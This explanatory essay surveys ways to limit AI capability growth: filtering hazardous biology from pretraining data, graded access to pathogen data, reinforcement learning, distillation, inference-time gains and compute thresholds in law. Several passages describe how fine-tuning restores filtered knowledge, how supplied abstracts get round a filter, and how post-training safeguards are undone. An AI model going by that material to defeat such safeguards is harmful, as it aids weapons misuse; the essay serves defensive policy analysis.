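A limit on selected data can remove far less text than a cap on all human text. A model that misses one page of good prose can learn the same grammar from millions of others, so a general limit has to remove a large share of the supply before it has much effect. Specialised facts appear in few documents, and if those are removed, neither a larger model nor another pass over the remaining text will supply the missing facts.

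In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed 8.4% of documents to keep models from learning one area of biology, deliberately removing more than necessary. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla fit, a developer with 8.4% less text could reach the same loss with a model about 9% larger and no extra training compute. The developer could also replace the removed text with other text, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

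### How a filter works

Developers usually build a filter around a classifier, a small model that scores each document for how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject. They choose a threshold, drop every document that scores above it, and train a new model on the rest.

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 950 dangerous documents and about 20,000 harmless ones, and lets 50 dangerous ones through.

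Unwanted material also turns up in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical content from a collection of web text and found that only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. One document they labelled was about hydroponic farming but briefly mentioned foodborne illness. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard this article or keep its medical content.

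Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens as well, in two ways. With masking, a flagged token stays in the model's context, but training doesn't adjust the parameters to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so it isn't in the context either. The classifier has to use the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security.

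### What three experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched documents for suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every document that contained two or more of them. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones.

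The researchers tested the filtered models on a public test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

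Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, filtering the documents for only one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The effect is modest, partly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing.

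They also found that a more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their most accurate classifier on a set of test documents. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller model had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect the test documents, which models had written, differed too much from real web pages.

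Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They estimated how much compute it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute with document filtering and a seven-thousandth with token removal. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, since their largest model took only about 900 times the compute of their smallest and they seem to have extended the trend well below any model they compared.

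The loss of ability was obvious in conversation, though. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Text removed | 8.4% of pretraining documents | Not reported | 18% of documents with the document filter |
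| Effect on other abilities | None observed | No significant drop | Slight loss in biology with token filtering |
| Cost of filtering | Under 1% of training compute | Not reported | A "small fraction" of training compute |

### Whether later training restores the ability

A developer can also suppress an ability after pretraining, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back because the knowledge is still in the parameters. A model whose training data was filtered to exclude the subject has to learn it from the beginning.

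O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology to see how long it would take to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted relearning better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after pretraining.

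Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips. Anyone who can do that much fine-tuning can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, noting that the test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of later training. Rathi and Radford did, comparing data filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. Reversing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing unlearning, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. This advantage for document filtering is smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies used different unlearning methods and measures of recovery.

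Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training to start filtering, it was about ten times less effective. A rule requiring filtering would therefore do little about models already trained, including those whose parameters anyone can download.

### Biological models without viral data

Some biological models train on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Sequences are easier to filter because databases usually record which organism each one came from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes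 animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

Retraining partly closed this gap. After some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who worked on the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so they must guess what to exclude. As long as the data remains online, other people can add it back.

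### Graded access to hazardous data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling data before it reaches any developer. Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data that could teach a model more dangerous abilities.

| Level | Examples of the data | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
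| 2 | Data on host range for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on transmission or immune evasion for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better or cause worse disease than known natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would have to work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that have passed a check. The operator could refuse to release the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such environments, but not for large AI training runs, which would need a lot of expensive, secure computing.

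The proposal covers only newly created data. This avoids the main weakness of rules for web text, since a laboratory can control results it has not yet published. Few people have the money and expertise to produce such results. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. Data that is already public would still be available for fine-tuning.

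*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that open data matters most during an outbreak, when the case for restricting it is also strongest. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the restrictions could still be a problem in the first few weeks.

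Other proposals focus less on what models learn. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would grade access to finished tools based on the tool's risk and who wants to use it. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access to American biological data partly because the data is scattered and hard to combine. Such a scheme could improve some biological models by giving approved researchers more data to train on.

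### What a filter cannot withhold

A model can use information supplied at inference even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so a user with a search tool could get round the filter. The researchers reply that such a user could read the source without the model's help. That only partly answers the concern, because a capable model might explain and combine sources that a novice could not follow.

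Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and access to the abstracts.

A model may also learn from small amounts of text that the filter misses. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and it still learned some basic French. A more capable model might work out missing facts from the biology and chemistry it was allowed to learn, a possibility that none of the three filtering experiments tested.

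Much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Data on how viruses escape immunity can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and a filter can't separate the two uses. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes excluding large swaths of data as the main option, but notes that the most competitive models use all the data available. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mostly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a full version to vetted users, which would withhold the ability from most people but not from the company.

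Filtering is even less suited to abilities that models don't learn from a distinct set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Planning seems more like those tendencies. Models learn some of it from recipes, military histories and mathematical proofs, and removing all such text would leave little to train on.

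Code is easier to recognise in training data than planning is, but a model trained without it would be useless as a programming assistant. Removing only code for attacks would do little to withhold the ability to attack, because finding a security hole to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Filtering documents also doesn't prevent models from learning about programming through reinforcement learning.

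### Would it work on a frontier model?

The published experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 44,000 times the compute used to train one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and about 2.5 million times that used to train Rathi and Radford's largest.

Across the model sizes Rathi and Radford tested, filtering worked better on larger models. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. Filters also miss more hazardous text in datasets as large as those used for frontier models. Suppose 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token dataset is hazardous and the filter misses one hazardous token in a hundred. The model would still train on 300 million hazardous tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the knowledge that filtering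 had removed.

Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford identified medical data using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model for this, although it could use human experts or its previous model.

Most frontier companies already do some filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies which mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining did not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Filtering would probably make a frontier model worse at recalling specialised facts. It is much less clear whether filtering would stop a model that can reason and search from helping someone use those facts.

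### How far behind a withheld ability falls

As a rough estimate from Rathi and Radford's results, a 30-fold handicap would set medical ability back about 1.3 years if effective compute grows 15x a year, and a 7,000-fold handicap would set it back about 3.3 years. Because the handicap increased with model size, medical ability also improved more slowly from one model to the next, while most other abilities kept improving at nearly the old rate.

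Removing selected training data can change which abilities grow without affecting general capability much. Filtering out more subjects would hold back more abilities, but it would not slow a model's progress in programming or mathematics unless the filter also removed the data that teaches those skills.

If models speed up AI research, withholding machine learning papers from their training data could slow the development of their successors. The effect may be limited, though, because much of that research consists of programming, mathematics and planning, and the company could let the model read the papers at inference.

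## What retraining adds, and what improves without it

A company that keeps machine learning papers out of its training data can still paste one into the model's input. The model may then give better answers, but its parameters stay the same, so only the company's use of the model has changed. Retraining means changing the parameters or training a successor. Most cases are easy to classify this way, but a limit on retraining would also need a rule for those that aren't.

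### Where retraining begins

| Case | What changes | Retraining? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new pretraining run | Training produces a new set of parameters from scratch | Yes |
| Continued pretraining on more text | The existing parameters | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The existing parameters | Yes |
| A small fine-tune | Some of the parameters, or a few extra ones | Yes |
| Distillation | The parameters of the model that learns, but not of the model it learns from | Yes, for the learner |
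| A model that updates from use | The parameters if the company trains on records of use, otherwise only stored notes | Sometimes |
| A written memory file | A text that the model reads later | No |
| A better prompt | The instructions the model receives | No |

LoRA, a common and cheap way to fine-tune a model, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones, often less than 1% as many. The new parameters are part of the model, because training sets their values and they help compute every output. A company that used LoRA would therefore be wrong to say it had left the model unchanged.

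Prompt tuning is harder to classify. A training procedure searches for a sequence of numbers that improves the model's answers when software puts it before the user's text. The sequence works like a prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. Still, it makes more sense to count this as retraining, because the developer needs training data and a training procedure to find the numbers.

Some changes to a model's parameters teach it nothing. For example, developers often round the parameters so that the model fits on cheaper chips. A definition that covers any change to the parameters would include this rounding. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by covering only processes that optimise the parameters.

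Memory files are harder to deal with because they can look exactly like learning. Suppose a programming assistant spends an hour on Monday finding out that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running, and writes this in a file. On Tuesday it reads the file and starts the database first. The customer would say the assistant has learned something, but deleting the file would return it to where it was on Monday morning. If the developer collects such files from thousands of customers and trains the next version on them, that is retraining. A product advertised as learning from its users might do either, and the users often couldn't tell which.

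Unlike parameters, notes must be read again each time the model uses them, which takes computation, and only so much text fits into the model's input. Many skills are also hard to write down, so a page of advice on proving theorems helps a model much less than practice on 10,000 theorems.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers provide that practice through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a contest problem in mathematics whose answer is 204, it works roughly like this:

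1. The model writes 16 solutions. They differ because software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a score of 1 or 0. Suppose four solutions are right.
3. The training software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
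4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these numbers.
5. The slightly changed model moves on to another problem.

The model writes its own solutions, so nobody has to supply them. A set of 10,000 problems with 200 tokens each contains 2 million tokens. If the model writes 16 solutions of 5,000 tokens to each problem, it produces 800 million tokens of training data, 400 times as much. The next pass through the same problems produces new data, because the model has changed and makes different mistakes.

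With this method, the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, because every score then equals the average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right solution in 16. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 6,250. So the base model must already be able to solve the problems occasionally, or the developer must start with easier ones.

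*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained model. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training raised the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest. The model's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek later reported that this training took about 101,000 chip-hours, roughly 4% of the chip-hours used to pretrain the base model.

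DeepSeek still needed problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by having a model write its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. In some problems, the model is given the program and has to work out the output from the input, or the input from the output. In others, it has to work out the program from example inputs and outputs. The model is rewarded for solving problems and for proposing ones that are hard but solvable. It gets a high reward for proposing a problem that it solves in one attempt out of eight, and none for proposing one that it always or never solves.

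This training raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average score on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all the practice problems were about code. The researchers used no human-written problems, but the base model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human text and code. A cap on human text could have made the base model worse, but it would not have restricted the training that followed.

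This works best in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. For other work, developers build environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act and software can score the result. Anthropic has several thousand of them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A data rule could treat environments as training data and restrict their sale or number, but models can also help build them.

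### Does this training create ability or draw it out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the answer is mostly no. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

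Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model does much better with 256 because it still has a small chance of solving the second problem. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Each base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. On this view, training makes a model choose its best methods more reliably but makes its attempts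 somewhat less varied.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. This is a serious problem for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only correct answers whose reasoning another model also judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts.

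In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Where it was already strong, as in much of mathematics, the range of problems it could solve grew little or shrank.

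These results can be partly reconciled. Reinforcement learning on familiar material seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can probably add new ones. But all of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and developers now do far more reinforcement learning than any of these teams could afford.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the gains from reinforcement learning stop once a model reliably does what its base model could do occasionally, and further progress needs a better base model. If ProRL is a better guide, more reinforcement learning can keep extending what the model can do. The gains can be very large in either case.

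### OpenAI's loss figures

For frontier models, the most useful evidence comes from the loss figures Pachocki published in November 2026. They cover base models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If capability rises while the loss stays the same, the improvement probably did not come from pretraining.

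GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. In terms of probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token about 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.8 gives it 45%. (These are geometric means.)

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, yet their losses on OpenAI's chart differ little. Over the same period, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 125.8 to 153.8. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 28-point increase is about two years of progress at that rate.

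Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the index to compare several individual models. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report on his article.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores don't seem to depend much on Anthropic having calculated them, since Epoch AI's own index gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1.

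GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. The gain was smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Not all 22 points can be credited to changes in the parameters. Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to reason at length, so they use far more computation on each answer than GPT-4o does, and the index doesn't separate the two effects. Loss on code could also miss improvements in a base model's other knowledge. Still, given these models' results, it is hard to argue that pretraining explains most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

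On the same index, non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year after September 2024, while the frontier as a whole improved by 14. If the frontier would have improved by only 6 points a year without reasoning models, then as a rough estimate, reasoning accounts for more than half of the growth. That share is probably too high, because non-reasoning models would probably have improved faster if developers hadn't moved staff and chips away from them.

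There is other evidence that growth sped up around this time. Epoch AI compared four capability measures, found strong signs of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The first reasoning models came out five months later, so they can't fully explain the change unless the April date is slightly off.

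### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for some years before it began to fall again. The flat period fits quite well with the view, reasonable at the start of 2025, that pretraining was finished as the main source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at inference instead.

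Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more specific version of the first explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of chips available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw presents this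 as the explanation that others have to improve on, without claiming that it is definitely right.

If gw is right, part of the fall comes from catching up and should slow down. If AI systems are producing more and more of the improvements, the fall could continue or speed up. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures but would like to see them plotted against training compute instead of dates. Such a plot would show how much of OpenAI's progress came from better methods and how much from training larger models.

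The curve itself is also open to doubt, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file of code has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. If a model predicts the whole file equally well, its total error stays the same but is spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its base models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the flat line suggests. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 avoids the problem, because both use the newer tokenizer.

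The amount of held-out code is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Random noise is less of a concern than systematic bias, because every model is tested on the same code. Developers who put more code in their training data would lower this loss without improving the model as much at other things. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the held-out code, later models trained on similar output would also predict it better.

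Even so, the newest models are clearly more capable, and Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. This doesn't prove that better pretraining was the cause, because post-training was improving at the same time. The flat years are clearer evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning than 2026 is of the effect of pretraining. But a limit that covered only reinforcement learning would now miss growth from pretraining, which looked almost exhausted two years ago.

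### Learning from another model's outputs

Reinforcement learning requires a model that sometimes succeeds. Distillation avoids this requirement by training the model on a better model's successes. A developer sends many problems to the stronger model, or teacher, discards the solutions with wrong answers, and fine-tunes the weaker model, or student, to predict the remaining solutions token by token. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens if the developer has access to them, but competitors of the teacher's developer usually get only the text.

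DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, an openly available 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek had prepared mostly by having its own stronger reasoning model solve problems.

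A model learns more easily from distillation than from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a solution of 5,000 tokens earns a single score, which doesn't show which steps made it right or wrong, whereas distillation gives the student model a target for every token. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, let models solve problems that their base models couldn't.

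In 2026, American developers complained that competitors, especially in China, were collecting outputs from American models on a large scale to train their own. The developers want protection from these competitors, but their claim is plausible because the practice works well and costs little. Their terms of service forbid it, and they can close suspicious accounts or show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures don't stop someone who spreads the requests over enough accounts.

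Distillation can also help advance the frontier within a single company. A developer can train a very large model that is too expensive to sell, distil it into a smaller one, and then give the smaller model much more reinforcement learning than would be affordable for the large one. A rule that limited only the largest training run would not restrict the later steps.

### Gains with the parameters fixed

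A finished model can get better results by using more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 with one solution per problem. When DeepSeek used 64 times the computation to generate 64 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. This works because wrong solutions tend to give different answers, while right ones give the same answer.

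Repeated sampling works even better with a reliable checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt real software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, more than the best single-attempt system at the time. The benchmark's own tests identified the successful repairs. Without such a check, a correct solution may be among the 250 attempts but impossible to pick out. Majority voting, which needs no checker, stopped helping after a few hundred samples.

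Tools let a model do things it otherwise can't do, or can't do reliably. A language model can easily make a mistake multiplying two 12-digit numbers, but it can write a line of code that gets the product right. The software around the model can also divide a long job into parts, save intermediate results and test each part before moving on. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

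Checking each step can greatly improve a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the job correctly is 37%. If software detects every failed step and lets the model try again once, the chance rises to 99%, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, is an unusually clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules a model must work out by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses for all developers. It scored 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at a given moment.

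Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference shows how much a capability measurement can depend on the set-up. These puzzles are probably a favourable case, because keeping track of earlier actions is a large part of solving them. Better memory management would do little for a model that fails because it can't follow an argument. OpenAI may well also have trained Astra to work with such features, in which case some of the benefit comes from earlier retraining.

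Limits on training runs don't restrict these gains. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing compute thresholds, including the EU's at 10^25 FLOP, place no obligations on inference. In Ansari's example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the developer uses repeated attempts or longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

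Governments could regulate inference directly, for instance by making cloud companies monitor or limit large users. Ansari examined 20 ways of doing this and found that commercial technology for 15 of them is in production. But these methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a determined state. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can avoid most of them. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a few large training runs.

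### How far a fixed model can go

Suppose a law stopped all retraining tomorrow. Products would keep improving for a while, since companies could write better software, build up memory files and let models reason for longer. The improvements would get expensive, though. The formula for repeated attempts gives an idea of how quickly, if a perfect checker is available:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
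| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

A company can afford 299 attempts at an important software repair, and perhaps 30,000 at a famous mathematical problem, but not at everyday tasks. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a model often makes the same mistake each time. The number of attempts needed is therefore usually higher than these figures.

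A company pays to retrain a model once, and everyone who uses it afterwards benefits. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 50%, users need about 5 attempts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of solving the problem. The company can then use the improved model to attempt harder problems, train it on the new successes, and repeat. A fixed model needs as many attempts to solve a hard problem the second time as the first, unless someone saves the solution in a form it can read.

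How much a fixed model can improve also depends on how good it already is. In Pachocki's account, GPT-3 was the model that could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 was good enough at chain-of-thought reasoning that OpenAI decided to develop reasoning models. Better prompts would have helped GPT-2 very little, because it could barely write coherent paragraphs. Each advance in pretraining made new ways of using a model worthwhile, and developers then spent a year or more learning to exploit them.

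After a freeze on retraining, capabilities would probably grow fairly rapidly as companies made better use of existing models, then much more slowly as they ran out of easy improvements. It is hard to say how long the first period would last. Nobody has tested this on a frontier model, because developers usually replace their models within months and have little reason to find out everything an old one can do. Today's models may have more unused ability than their predecessors, since they are better at using tools and correcting their own mistakes. Chips will also keep getting cheaper, which would let a fixed model reason for longer at the same price even if its software stopped improving.

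## What a limit on training could measure

A cap or gate on training lets some runs go ahead, so it needs a threshold to separate them from the rest, unlike a ban on all retraining, which any training run would break. The main candidates for what to measure are training compute, loss, scores on capability tests, and the amount or type of data. Ideally, developers would know the measure's value before training starts, it would mean the same thing at every company, it would follow capability closely, and outsiders could check it, but none of the four meets all these criteria.

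### Training compute in law

Legislators have mostly chosen to measure compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish information about their models' risks and report serious safety incidents. Neither law caps the size of a training run, though legislators could use the same thresholds to do so.

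The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this choice by saying that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that developers can easily estimate. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for each token, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). If Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

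Developers choose both numbers in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. European law relies on this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Compute is a less reliable guide to capability, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff in October 2026 that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. If OpenAI's model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Microsoft's would have used 5 × 10^25, and only OpenAI's would be above California's threshold. Suleyman was praising his own company's model, but a fourfold difference is plausible when efficiency improves about threefold a year.

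### Why a fixed threshold misses more each year

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective every year. The table applies this rate to a law that sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just become worrying.

| Years after the law | Compute needed for an equally capable model | What a run at the threshold would have taken with the original methods |
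| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

After three years, a developer can build an equally worrying model with less than a twentieth of the compute, so the law doesn't apply to it. After about four and a half years, training such a model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose. Chips also get cheaper. If they improve by 1.4x a year for the same money, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the two trends together cut the cost of such a model to about a sixtieth in three years, so many more people can afford one.

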